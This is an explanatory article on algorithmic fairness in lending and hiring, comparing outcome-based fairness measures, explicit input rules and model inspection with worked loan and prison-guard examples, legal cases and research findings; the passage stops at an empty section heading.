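# Three approaches to fairness in algorithmic systems: target outcomes, explicit rules and model inspection

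## How an automated decision is made and where fairness can be specified

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether computer systems that help make decisions about people treat individuals and groups justly. Banks use such systems to grant and price loans, employers to sort job applications, courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and public agencies to choose whom to investigate for fraud. In the years after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, researchers proposed many competing numerical tests for unfair discrimination, but the debate had largely died out by the end of the 1970s. It revived after the news organization ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS, software that US courts use to predict reoffending, wrongly marked Black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The company behind COMPAS disputed the analysis and maintained that its tool was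 fair.

People have tried three approaches to making automated decisions fair. An outcome-based approach specifies what a system's results should look like across groups, then measures whether they match. A rule-based approach sets in advance which inputs, steps or reasons a decision may or may not use. Model inspection examines how the system reaches its outputs, through its data, code, training target, explanations of individual decisions or internal workings. All three usually concern protected characteristics, which are traits such as race, sex and age on which the law forbids discrimination. The approaches apply at different stages of a decision, and a loan decision illustrates this.

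### From past loans to a decision

A lender that wants to automate its decisions starts with records of its past loans. Each record contains what the lender knew when the borrower applied and what happened afterward. The information known at application, such as income, existing debt, credit history and the size of the loan, provides the inputs. The recorded outcome is the label, which the model learns to predict from the inputs. Here the label might be "repaid" or "defaulted", and someone has to decide whether a default means one missed payment, three, or a debt that the lender has given up on collecting. In *The Input Fallacy*, a law article on credit pricing, Gillis (2022) writes the inputs as x and the outcome that the lender derives from them, such as a default risk or an interest rate, as y.

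A learning algorithm then searches for a formula, called the model, that predicts the label from the inputs with few errors on the past loans. Developers hold back some of the records to test the model, because success on loans it has already learned from proves little about new ones. They usually try several versions and keep the one that does best on a chosen measure of performance (Suresh and Guttag, 2019, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*). That choice affects groups even if nobody thinks about them. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) treats choosing a model as an implicit choice about how it will behave toward different parts of society.

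The model turns a new applicant's inputs into a score, in this case the estimated probability that she will repay. The lender has set a threshold, the lowest score it will accept. If the threshold is 0.70 and her score is 0.83, she gets the loan. A higher threshold reduces defaults but turns away more people who would have repaid, so a cautious lender would set it higher than a lender that wanted to grow.

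Actual procedures vary a good deal around this outline. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, audited a US online platform where software approves and prices personal loans with no human involved. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* (2025), a settlement document whose allegations Earnest denies, describes three automated stages for applications at Earnest, a private student lender. "Knockout rules" in the early stages rejected anyone who failed a fixed condition. One rejected every non-citizen without a green card before the company had estimated the applicant's ability to repay. Until 2018, employees could also override the model on approval and price.

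### Two groups of 1,000 applicants

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 people from group B apply for the same loan, and 800 people in group A and 600 in group B would repay it. The base rate, the share of a group that actually has the outcome the model predicts, is therefore 80% in A and 60% in B. In each group, the model approves 90% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

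| Group A | Would repay | Would not repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 720 (true positives) | 40 (false positives) | 760 |
| Denied | 80 (false negatives) | 160 (true negatives) | 240 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

| Group B | Would repay | Would not repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 540 (true positives) | 80 (false positives) | 620 |
| Denied | 60 (false negatives) | 320 (true negatives) | 380 |
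| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

In this example, a positive is a prediction that the applicant will repay, which leads to approval. True positives are approved applicants who would repay, and false positives are approved applicants who would default. True negatives are denied applicants who would have defaulted, and false negatives are denied applicants who would have repaid.

Who suffers from an error depends on what the system predicts. In lending, a false negative denies credit to a reliable borrower, while a false positive costs the lender money and may leave the borrower with a debt they cannot pay. In a system that predicts fraud or crime, a positive prediction is unwelcome, and a false positive puts an innocent person under suspicion.

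The true positive rate, the share of would-be repayers whom the model approves, is 720 out of 800 in group A and 540 out of 600 in group B, or 90% in each. The false positive rate, the share of would-be defaulters whom it approves, is 40 out of 200 and 80 out of 400, or 20% in each. Yet the selection rate, the share of the whole group that gets a loan, is 76% in A and only 62% in B. The difference comes entirely from the base rates. If p is a group's base rate, its selection rate is

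0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.7p

so a gap of 20 percentage points in repayment becomes a gap of 14 points in approvals, or 140 loans per thousand applicants. Whether those 140 loans are a sign of unfairness depends on which measure of fairness one adopts. It may also depend on why the base rates differ, and on whether the lender's records give them correctly.

### How unfairness enters

Members of group B may actually repay less often, because they have less money to repay with. Gillis uses the term "biased world" for inputs that reflect a borrower's earlier disadvantage or discrimination. Income is one example, given the pay gaps by race and sex in the United States. Debt is another, since high-interest lenders often target minorities, who then owe more. The lender did not cause these disadvantages, but in Gillis's account it carries them into a new area when it refuses these borrowers credit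 or charges them more for it. Suresh and Guttag call this historical bias and stress that it remains even with perfect measurement and sampling.

Faulty measurement is a different problem, in which the applicant's real situation may be fine but the number describing it is wrong. Credit scores have traditionally counted mortgage payments and loans from large financial institutions but not rent paid on time. If members of one group more often rent, or borrow from small local lenders, their scores will understate how reliable they are. Gillis also describes a lender that uses education as a substitute for ability, which it can't observe. If minority students are less likely to go to college than other students of equal ability, the lender will underrate them.

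The label can be faulty too, and then the model learns to predict the wrong thing. Nobody can observe all crime, so developers of tools for pre-trial detention train them on arrests, which depend on where the police look as well as on who offends. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a medical case in which developers used the cost of a patient's care to measure how much care the patient needed. Ordinary testing does not catch this mistake because it only checks how well the model predicts the label. A label can also be a past human decision. The Massachusetts Attorney General alleged that Earnest designed one of its models, at least in part, to reproduce earlier loan decisions that the office considered arbitrary.

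Finally, the data may represent some people poorly. Suresh and Guttag cite ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million pictures widely used to train image recognition. About 45% of the pictures came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India, and a model trained on it did worse at recognizing a bridegroom, for instance, in photographs from Pakistan or India. Even a representative sample can contain too few examples of a small minority for the model to learn much about them. In lending, a real lender could not fill in the bottom rows of the two tables above, because someone who never gets a loan can neither repay it nor default on it. Lenders therefore often build their models on accepted applicants only, as *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) points out, and then apply them to all applicants. If past decisions were unfair, they also affected whose repayment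 the lender could observe.

The remedy for unfairness in a model depends on its source. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses too many smiling women. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. Her colleague has a model that rates female job candidates too low, but collecting more data on women doesn't help. His model is trained to predict ratings by human assessors, so any prejudice in those ratings is also in the new data.

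The sources are hard to distinguish using the data alone. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a lending case in which women and men have different recorded repayment rates, which could reflect either a real difference or an error in the label. A lender that gave late payers in group A a month's grace before recording a default, but gave those in group B none, would record a lower repayment rate in B even if both groups paid equally well. The example of the 2,000 applicants avoids this difficulty by assuming that 800 and 600 are the true figures, which a lender usually cannot know.

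Leaving the protected characteristic out of the inputs does not necessarily stop it from influencing the decision, because other inputs can act as proxies. A proxy is a permitted input, or a combination of them, that carries information about a protected characteristic. The usual example is a zip code in a segregated city, but combinations can reveal more. Using data on Boston mortgage applications, Gillis found that the traditional credit variables together predicted race better than zip codes did.

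Groups may also differ in ways that the permitted inputs do not capture. The platform that Coots and colleagues audited excluded race and gender from its model. The researchers could not see its risk scores, so they built their own model from the same inputs, using 79,251 loans from 2019. Their model overestimated the risk that women would default and underestimated the risk for Black borrowers. The interest rates and defaults in the platform's records suggested that its model made the same errors. The researchers could not establish the cause, but one explanation they consider is that borrowers with similar finances differ in how much help they can get from family and friends when money is short.

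### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US discrimination law has two concepts for these situations. One is disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, as when a lender charges women more because they are women. The rough European equivalent is direct discrimination.

Disparate impact is unjustified harm to a group from a neutral practice. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court described such practices as "not intended to discriminate" but falling disproportionately on minorities. The rough European counterpart is indirect discrimination. A borrower who brings a disparate impact claim must identify the practice that causes the disparity, and the lender may then try to justify the practice as necessary for judging creditworthiness.

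The two concepts do not currently have equal backing. *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the federal consumer finance regulator has stopped using disparate impact under the main US statute on credit discrimination.

### Where each approach acts

Under an outcome-based approach, each of the 60 people in group B who would have repaid but whom the model turned down matters as part of a total. The auditor compares the 620 approvals in B with the 760 in A, or compares the groups' error rates, and checks whether the difference is larger than the standard allows. The auditor needs the decisions, each applicant's group and, for some measures, the repayment records. Group membership can be the hardest of these to get. US lenders are not allowed to collect applicants' race for loans other than mortgages, so Coots and colleagues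 had to rely on probabilities of each applicant's race that the platform had estimated from surnames and places of residence.

A rule-based approach specifies fairness earlier, before anyone has applied. The rules list the inputs that the model may not use, or the only ones it may. They can also regulate the steps of the decision, for example by forbidding automatic rejection on a certain ground or requiring a person to review each refusal. The test of whether the lender has treated this applicant properly is whether a forbidden input or step played a part in her case.

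Model inspection means trying to find out why her score fell below the threshold. An inspector might change her inputs one at a time to see how the score changes, read the weights in a simple model, or examine the training data and the label to see what the model learned to predict. The inspector might find that her income and debts were good enough but that the college she attended lowered her score.

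Philosophers have long distinguished fairness of procedure from fairness of outcome. Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, connect disparate treatment with procedure and disparate impact with outcome. In legal practice, rules and outcome tests do not fit neatly into these two categories. Gillis points out that a disparate impact case begins with a difference in outcomes, then quickly turns to which input produced the difference and whether the lender had a good reason to use that input.

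Real systems often combine the approaches, and the Earnest settlement requires all three. One of the company's models weighed the average loan default rate at the applicant's college, and the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that this penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million and to test its models every year for compliance with fair lending law. It also agreed not to use the college default rate or the school's rank as inputs, and not to automatically reject non-citizens without a green card. Finally, it must keep an inventory of each model's algorithms, training data and parameters, adopt methods to ensure that its models are interpretable, and give the true reasons in every refusal letter.

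All three approaches require a value judgment, but at different points. Setting a target for outcomes means choosing which groups to compare, whether their approval rates or their error rates should match, and how large a gap to tolerate. Whoever writes explicit rules must decide what a lender may legitimately hold against an applicant, and people disagree about whether that includes the repayment records of strangers who went to the same college. Inspecting a model can show how much an applicant's college lowered their score, but calling that a fault requires a view about which reasons are fair.

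## The case for setting target outcomes and testing results

An applicant who is refused a loan goes without it whether the model relied on her race, her zip code, or a combination of forty inputs that nobody at the lender has considered. Supporters of the outcome-based approach therefore start with what happens to people. If a lender refuses one group much more often than another, or charges it more, they think the lender should have to justify the difference, even if every input seems unobjectionable.

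Gillis also points out that US fair lending law developed around loan officers and short lists of inputs, when an examiner could ask whether each input had an understandable connection with repayment. A learning algorithm finds correlations, which may have no explanation that anyone can check. Gillis's example is a model that considers whether a borrower has an Android phone. Buying a different phone would hardly change anyone's risk of default, so the phone presumably stands for something else, perhaps income, but an examiner who knows only that the model uses phone type can't tell what. Gillis uses the term "input fallacy" for the belief that controlling such a model's inputs will make it non-discriminatory.

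A regulator also cannot tell from a list of inputs whether a new input will widen or narrow the gap between groups. Records of rent payments, for instance, could help reliable borrowers whose credit scores are misleadingly low. The regulator can find out by running the model with and without those records and comparing the prices. Automation makes this easier because an automated lender has a complete pricing rule before it makes any loans. With loan officers, regulators had to wait for decisions about real customers.

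Testing results is also an established practice. US lenders have had a legal duty not to discriminate for about fifty years, and *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how lenders meet it. Every interviewee at a regulated lender described a unit responsible for fair lending, and nearly all believed they had to test their models. Lenders usually sort their models by risk and save the fullest tests for those that approve or price loans. Fear of regulators was the main reason the work continued, and one lawyer said the company wouldn't do the review at all without the legal risk. The interviews took place before the federal consumer finance regulator dropped disparate impact from its main credit rule, when lenders were under more pressure than they are now.

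### Measures of group fairness

Each of the common measures compares one or two rates across groups. In the formulas below, G is the applicant's group, D = 1 means the lender approves the loan, and Y = 1 means the applicant would repay it. The vertical bar can be read as "among", so P(D = 1 | G = A) is the share of group A that the lender approves. The figures come from the earlier example, in which 1,000 people from each group apply for the same loan.

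Statistical parity, also known as demographic parity, requires equal selection rates:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

The lender approves 76% of group A and 62% of group B, a gap of 14 percentage points, so the model fails. In *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) consider this gap the measure that US courts are likely to choose. One practical reason is that an auditor can calculate approval rates from the decisions alone, whereas error rates depend on who would have repaid, and a lender never learns whether the people it turned down would have done so.

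The impact ratio uses the same two numbers but divides them:

impact ratio = P(D = 1 | G = B) / P(D = 1 | G = A) = 0.62 / 0.76 = 0.82

Under the four-fifths rule, which US agencies adopted in 1978 for hiring and promotion, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact. The example passes, but it would fail with 13 fewer approvals in group B. In December 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, approved a final rule rescinding its guidelines on employee selection, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that the four-fifths rule is among the rescinded standards, but that employers remain liable for disparate impact under the Civil Rights Act. Black and colleagues found that lenders' usual tests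 include the same ratio and the standardized mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalized odds, which compares people who would behave alike. It requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

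P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

The example satisfies both equations because, in each group, the lender approves 90% of applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would default. A weaker version, equal opportunity, keeps only the equation for people who would repay. It suits cases where the main worry is wrongly refusing someone.

As *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) explains, the motivation for equalized odds is that a perfectly accurate model can satisfy it even when base rates differ. Statistical parity rules out such a model. A lender with perfect foresight would approve exactly the 800 people in group A and the 600 in group B who would repay. Its impact ratio would be 0.75, so it would fail the four-fifths rule, which the less accurate model passes.

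Predictive parity starts from the decision instead of the person's later behavior. It requires that an approval be correct equally often in every group:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

In group A, 720 of the 760 approved applicants would repay, or 94.7%. In group B, 540 of 620 would repay, or 87.1%. An approved borrower from group B is therefore more than twice as likely to default as one from group A, so the model fails the test.

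Calibration applies the same idea to scores. If S is the score, the estimated probability of repayment, then among the people in each group who receive a score of s, the share who repay should be s:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) = s

Of the people with a score of 0.83, for instance, 83% should repay in both groups. The example contains only decisions, but suppose the model gave one high score to everyone it approved and one low score to everyone it denied. Of all 1,380 approved applicants, 1,260 would repay, so the high score for both groups combined should be 0.913, which is too low for group A and too high for group B. The low score would be 0.226, which is also too low for A, where 33.3% of denied applicants would repay, and too high for B, where 15.8% would.

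| Measure | Result in the example | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 76% of A and 62% of B approved | No |
| Four-fifths rule | Impact ratio of 0.82 | Yes |
| Equalized odds | Rates of 90% and 20% in both groups | Yes |
| Predictive parity | 94.7% of approvals correct in A, 87.1% in B | No |
| Calibration, with two scores | High score of 0.913 too low for A, too high for B | No |

Researchers have proved that some conflicts between fairness measures are unavoidable when base rates differ between groups, so a developer has to choose a measure before building a target into a model.

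### Building a target into a model

Developers can act on the training data, on the training itself or on the finished model's decisions.

One way to change the data is to give some records more weight than others. Suppose that the 2,000 applicants were past borrowers and that the lender now trains a new model on their records. Of the 2,000, 1,400 repaid, or 70%. If repayment had nothing to do with group, each group would contain 700 people who repaid and 300 who defaulted. The developer weights each record by this expected number divided by the actual one:

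| | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 700 / 800 = 0.875 | 300 / 200 = 1.5 |
| Group B | 700 / 600 = 1.17 | 300 / 400 = 0.75 |

The algorithm then counts a default in group A as one and a half defaults, and one in group B as three quarters of a default. Both groups repay at the same rate in the weighted data, so an input that was useful mainly because it revealed a person's group becomes much less useful. Reweighting works with almost any algorithm, but it does not guarantee equal approval rates. For example, the groups may still differ in income, and income may predict repayment within each group. The developer therefore has to measure approval rates afterward.

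A more direct method changes what the algorithm tries to achieve. Training normally aims for the smallest loss, a number that grows as predictions get worse. The developer can add a penalty for disparity:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × gap between the groups' selection rates

The number λ (lambda) sets how much weight the algorithm gives to reducing disparity. At zero, the algorithm optimizes only for accuracy, and as λ rises, it allows more errors to reduce the gap. Developers can instead set a fixed limit on disparity. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) limited the difference in selection rates to 20 percentage points in some of their experiments with Fairlearn, a free software package. With either method, the developer needs to know each person's group during training, but the finished model can work without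 that information.

The last method leaves the scores alone and gives each group its own threshold. To reach statistical parity in the loan example without denying more people in group A, the lender would lower the threshold for group B until it had approved 140 more people. Only 60 of the people it had denied in group B would repay. Even if it approved all 60, the other 80 new loans would end in default. The false positive rate in group B would rise from 20% to 40%, so equalized odds would no longer hold.

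Hardt, Price and Srebro estimated what such targets cost a lender, using 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. They assumed a loan was worth making if the borrower had at least an 82% chance of not defaulting, which corresponded to a common cutoff score of 620. The most profitable policy set a separate threshold for each race with no fairness target. A single threshold for everyone earned 99.3% of that profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and statistical parity 69.8%. Equalized odds required two thresholds per group, with a lottery for people whose scores fell between them, because one threshold can't usually match both rates. All these figures depend on the recorded defaults being accurate. If the records overstate one group's defaults, they also overstate the cost of lending to that group.

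Few US lenders go this far. Black and colleagues found that many of them interpret the ban on disparate treatment to mean that they must keep information about protected characteristics out of model development altogether. They often separate the staff who build models from the staff who test them for disparities. One engineer described colleagues who were told to change a model but not allowed to see the analysis that had identified the problem. Another company gave its developers a tool that estimated disparities but limited how often they could use it, because after 150 tries they might in effect have worked out the applicants' race.

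### The search for a less discriminatory alternative

A lender that will not use group membership to build a model can still use it to choose between finished models, and disparate impact law gives it a reason to do so. Cen and colleagues explain that even when an employer has justified a practice as a business need, the person suing can win by showing that there was a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a practice that would have met the same need with a smaller disparity and without undue hardship for the employer. Similar reasoning applies in lending.

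Such alternatives are plausible because many models can be about equally accurate. In the loan example, the model makes 260 errors on 2,000 applicants. Suppose a second model makes the same decisions in group A but approves 560 would-be repayers and 100 would-be defaulters in group B. It also makes 260 errors, but it approves 66% of group B, so the gap in approval rates shrinks from 14 points to 10. The lender may not consider it equally good, because it adds 20 loans that people repay and 20 that they don't, and a default usually costs more than a repaid loan earns.

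The simplest way to find alternatives is to train the same kind of model again. Training is partly random, for example in which records the algorithm learns from and in what order, so each run produces a slightly different model. Hays and colleagues trained about 4 million small models on public data about incomes, employment and New York mortgages, and compared selection rates for white people and everyone else. For a given dataset and type of model, the spread between the largest and smallest disparity was often about 20%, while the most and least accurate models usually differed by less than 5%. Choosing the model with the smallest disparity therefore reduced accuracy only slightly in most cases. The main exception was one type of model trained on the mortgage data, where this choice might have reduced accuracy by about 5%.

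Critics of the idea object that a search like this never ends, because the next model might always be better. Hays and colleagues answer with a stopping rule. Let c be the cost of training one more model and b the value of reducing the disparity by one unit. The lender may stop when

b × expected reduction from one more model ≤ c

If another model costs $1,000 and reducing the gap by one percentage point is worth $50,000, the search should continue as long as the expected reduction from the next model is more than 0.02 points. The lender can't know the expected reduction, but it can set an upper limit by multiplying the remaining gap, which is the most any model could remove, by the chance that the next model beats the best one so far. That chance is probably small after many models in a row have failed to do so. If the gap is 10 points and the chance is at most 0.2%, the expected reduction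 is at most 0.02 points, so the search can stop. The lender could show this calculation to a court.

In the experiments, after about 60 models each further one improved the result by only hundredths of a percent, and sometimes fewer than 10 were enough. With the stopping rule, training typically continued for tens of models longer than necessary. Training all 4 million models on rented computers would have cost about $165. Hays and colleagues warn that real lenders have much larger datasets, so each model would cost more to train and the models would probably be more alike, leaving less to gain from retraining.

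Lenders' practices vary widely. Most of the lenders that Black and colleagues heard about remove one input at a time, retrain the model and check whether the disparity shrinks. A few build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest of those that perform within 1% or 2% of the best. Fair lending staff and modelers nearly always negotiate how much performance loss to allow, and some modelers reject any loss. One vendor found this refusal inconsistent, since the same companies let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% in ordinary use before they retrain it. Executives can also decide that a fairer alternative is not worth the cost and accept the legal risk.

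The search is much harder for an outsider. The person suing has to prove that an alternative exists, but usually has neither the lender's data nor the money to train a model as large as the lender's. To get around this, Cen and colleagues derive a formula for the smallest prediction loss that a model of a given size can achieve at each level of disparity. An auditor could estimate the formula's seven unknown constants by training as few as seven small models with different penalties for disparity, then extrapolate to a model as large as the lender's. If the lender's model has a much larger disparity than the formula predicts for its level of accuracy, a better one was available. The auditor would need test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the model's size and of how much data the lender trained it on, but no access to the model itself.

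The formula fitted well, though not perfectly, in tests on data for 10,000 made-up individuals. Cen and colleagues have not tried it on a real lender's or employer's model. The formula covers only statistical parity. Seven is the minimum, but their own tests used 100 different penalties, and they trained three models with each. They leave open whether a court would accept proof that a better model could exist instead of requiring the model itself.

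### Gillis's test for lenders

Gillis wants regulators to center fair lending law on testing results. In her proposed test, the lender chooses its inputs and algorithm and arrives at a pricing rule. The regulator applies that rule to a dataset of hypothetical borrowers and records the price each would pay. It then judges whether the price differences between groups amount to discrimination, without considering which inputs the lender used.

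The borrowers are hypothetical, so the regulator can act before anyone takes out an unfairly priced loan. Using the same borrowers for every lender also allows a fair comparison, because real prices depend partly on who a lender's customers are. The dataset can include race even where lenders aren't allowed to collect it, and Gillis suggests that the regulator could keep the dataset secret so that lenders can't adjust their rules to it. The choice of borrowers affects the result. A rule that depends heavily on income will produce a large racial gap in a city where incomes differ by race, and hardly any gap where they don't.

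To judge the prices, the regulator could list the characteristics that justify a difference in price and test whether borrowers who share them pay the same. Suppose members of group B pay 9% interest on average and members of group A pay 8%, but the difference is only 0.3 percentage points among people with the same income, debts and size of loan. Then only the 0.3 points would count as possible discrimination. The longer the list, the less of the difference remains unexplained, and if the list contained everything that predicts default, no lender could fail the test.

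Unlike a rule about inputs, this leaves the lender free to use information that is not on the list. The lender could consider rent payments, for example, as long as similar borrowers in different groups were still charged about the same. Gillis acknowledges that the list might include characteristics, such as credit scores, that are themselves a source of disadvantage.

Alternatively, the regulator could compare the disparities under a new pricing rule with those under a baseline, such as traditional credit pricing. Gillis argues that pricing based on unequal incomes and debts will probably always produce disparities, and that forbidding them only in algorithmic pricing would set a far harsher standard than other lenders face. The online lender Upstart made a similar comparison after the federal consumer finance regulator sent it a "no-action letter" in 2017. It compared its model's approvals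 and prices with those of a hypothetical model that used traditional credit data and no machine learning. Gillis suggests raising the baseline over time, because a fixed one would become too easy to beat as lending changed.

### Choices behind a target

Gillis leaves the final criteria open because she thinks nobody can set them without first deciding what discrimination law is for. Anyone who adopts an outcome-based approach has to make several choices like this that measurement can't settle.

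Testers first have to choose which groups to compare. US credit law covers age and several other characteristics, but an engineer told Black and colleagues that lenders mostly test for race and sex because regulators seem satisfied with that. A broad group's results can also hide differences within it. If group B consisted of 500 men and 500 women, and the lender approved 72% of the men and 52% of the women, the group's overall approval rate would still be 62% and its impact ratio 0.82, but the ratio for the women alone would be 0.68.

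The choice of measure depends on who should bear the burden of existing inequality. One lender in the interviews compares its model's predictions with each group's past default rates and considers the model low-risk if it does not widen the differences. This treats the existing gap as sufficient reason for unequal lending. A lender that aimed for statistical parity would itself have to make up for the gap, whatever its cause.

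Any tolerance for disparities is partly arbitrary as well. The loan example passes the four-fifths rule because the rule compares approval rates. Denial rates are 24% in group A and 38% in group B, so members of group B are almost 1.6 times as likely to be turned down. The number of applicants matters too, since a 14-point gap could easily be due to chance with only 20 people in each group. Regulators have never given lenders a numerical threshold, and some of the people Black and colleagues interviewed said they would welcome one.

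People also disagree about who counts as similar. Age and marital status can help predict default, but the law forbids lenders from treating people differently because of them. Lenders may consider income, so a woman who earns less than a man because of discrimination at work can pay more for her loan and still count as equally treated under this test.

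## The case for writing explicit rules

An individual applicant can learn very little from a target for group results. The lender may meet it exactly and still turn her down, and she can't know what would have changed the decision. Supporters of explicit rules want the lender to commit to its criteria in advance. If it announces that it will consider only income, existing debts and past repayments, people can argue about that rule before it affects anyone. Applicants know what the lender will judge them on, and anyone it refuses can ask whether it applied the same rule to her as to everyone else.

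A rule can also be fair whatever results it produces, as a properly run lottery is fair whoever wins. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues take this view of hiring in *Algorithmic Accountability*. They would consider any difference in hiring between groups justified if an employer could measure the skill a job requires and hired on that basis alone. They also warn that an employer who adjusts its decisions to equalize results, regardless of who is qualified, may be guilty of intentional discrimination under *Ricci v. DeStefano*.

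Equal totals can also hide unfairness to individuals. In their lecture notes *Fairness in Machine Learning*, Procaccia and de Raaij (2026) imagine two groups of four people, each with two qualified members. A model accepts only the two qualified people in the first group and only the two unqualified people in the second. It achieves statistical parity because it selects half of each group, even though it judges everyone in the second group wrongly.

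### Rules on inputs

The most familiar rules concern what information a model may use. *Developments in the Law*, a Harvard Law Review survey of 75 US bills on discrimination by AI systems, lists regulating inputs as one of legislators' four main methods.

The simplest input rule excludes protected characteristics, so two applicants who differ only in race must get the same score. Gillis, a critic of input rules, grants that this one suits automated decisions well. A loan officer who has met an applicant can hardly prove that he ignored her race, but a lender can leave race out of a model, and a regulator can check the list of inputs. The rule applies even where the characteristic would improve the predictions. To explain why, Bartlett and colleagues give the example of an employer who believes that one group is less productive on average, treats each of its members as average, and so keeps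 passing over its most productive members.

Because other inputs can reveal a protected characteristic, a stricter rule also excludes proxies. Gillis describes a model bill by Hurley and Adebayo that would prohibit credit scores from giving significant weight to any data, or combination of data, highly correlated with traits such as race and sex. Deciding which proxies to exclude is difficult. Bartlett and colleagues quote the research director of Philadelphia's probation department: "If you wanted to remove everything correlated with race, you couldn't use anything."

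Under a narrower definition, an input is a proxy only if it is useful solely as a substitute for the protected characteristic. Almost no inputs meet that definition. Even a zip code has some value of its own in predicting default, because house prices rise and fall differently from place to place.

*Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) describes a method in which a computer searches a model for places where it uses a proxy, and a person then decides whether each use is appropriate. In *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, Fagan (2025) finds no clear legal test for proxies and proposes that a company use the available tool whose inputs have the least total power as proxies. One of Fagan's examples is a model that recommends promotions and marks down employees who take more paternity leave, which may be closely correlated with sex.

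The third kind of rule allows only approved inputs. Gillis reports that Prince and Schwarcz have proposed this for insurance. It reverses the burden of proof, because a company can't use a new kind of data until someone has justified it. In credit, the list could come from an economic model in which people repay out of their income and wealth, after paying living expenses and the cost of existing debts. Gillis doubts that anyone knows the full model. Research on small loans in developing countries, for instance, suggests that people may default less when they repay in public, because their reputation is at stake. A list confined to traditional inputs would also exclude people with little credit history. Gillis's experiments cast doubt on how much any of these rules reduces disparities.

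### The Input Accountability Test

Bartlett and colleagues propose a statistical test for deciding which inputs to approve. They base it on *Dothard v. Rawlinson*, a 1977 case about a prison system that set a minimum height and weight for guards. The prison system wanted strong guards but could not observe applicants' strength, so it used height and weight instead, which excluded many women. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that strength might be a legitimate requirement. It ruled against the prison system because the prison system had not shown how height and weight related to the strength the job demanded.

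In their example, six men and six women apply to be guards. The job requires a strength of at least 60 out of 100, which four of the men and two of the women have.

| Method of selection | Men accepted | Women accepted | Strong enough but rejected | Too weak but accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum height | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 2 women | 2 men |
| Minimum muscle mass | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 1 man, 1 woman | 1 man, 1 woman |
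| Exact test of strength | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | None | None |

Taller applicants are generally stronger in this example, so a rule that allowed any predictive input would allow height. But every mistake caused by using height favors a man or harms a woman. Measuring muscle mass leads to just as many mistakes, but they are divided evenly between the sexes, so Bartlett and colleagues would permit it. Selecting applicants by muscle mass would still fail the four-fifths rule badly, with an impact ratio of 0.5, and the exact test of strength would fail it badly too.

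Counting mistakes is only a rough guide, since one mistake affects half of the strong women and a quarter of the strong men. The full test uses averages and needs far more than 12 people. It has two steps:

height = c + α × strength + ε

ε = β₀ + β₁ × female

The first step uses records of existing employees to split each person's height into a part that strength explains and a remainder, ε. The second checks whether the remainder differs between women and men ("female" is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man). Height passes if β₁ is so close to zero that the difference could be due to chance. If height fails, the employer has to drop it, even if predictions become somewhat less accurate. In effect, the test checks whether men and women of equal strength differ in height, which makes it similar to equalized odds, but applied to an input instead of a decision.

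Bartlett and colleagues tried the test on simulated records of 800 prison employees, 256 of them women. A minimum height of 5 feet 10 inches failed because, after the test controlled for strength, women were still about 35 percentage points less likely than men to meet it. A minimum muscle mass passed because the difference was about 1 point, well within the range of chance. The size of a difference matters as well as its statistical significance. When the researchers simulated 2 million employees, a difference of 0.13 points was statistically significant even though they had built no bias into the data.

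The test is only as good as its measure of the target, which here is strength. If the prison measures strength by managers' ratings, and managers underrate strong women, a biased input may pass. A second, independent measure can reveal the error. In the simulation, biased ratings failed when Bartlett and colleagues tested them against muscle mass. An employer could also exclude women by demanding a strength of 80 for a job that needs only 60, and an exam that accurately tested for 80 would pass. The test is also harder to apply to learning algorithms, because they combine inputs in complicated ways and the basic test takes one input at a time. Bartlett and colleagues suggest how to extend it but do not work out the details.

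Gillis mainly objects that even ordinary credit inputs would probably fail the test. Suppose that among borrowers equally likely to repay, group A earns $60,000 on average and group B earns $50,000. Income would still differ by group after the test removed its relation to repayment, so the lender could not use it. If most inputs failed, the lender might have to charge everyone the same price. Bartlett and colleagues accept some loss of accuracy and expect a strict rule to push companies to find inputs that measure the target more directly. Such inputs are easier to find for strength, which a prison can test in an afternoon, than for the ability to repay a loan over several years.

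### Published points systems

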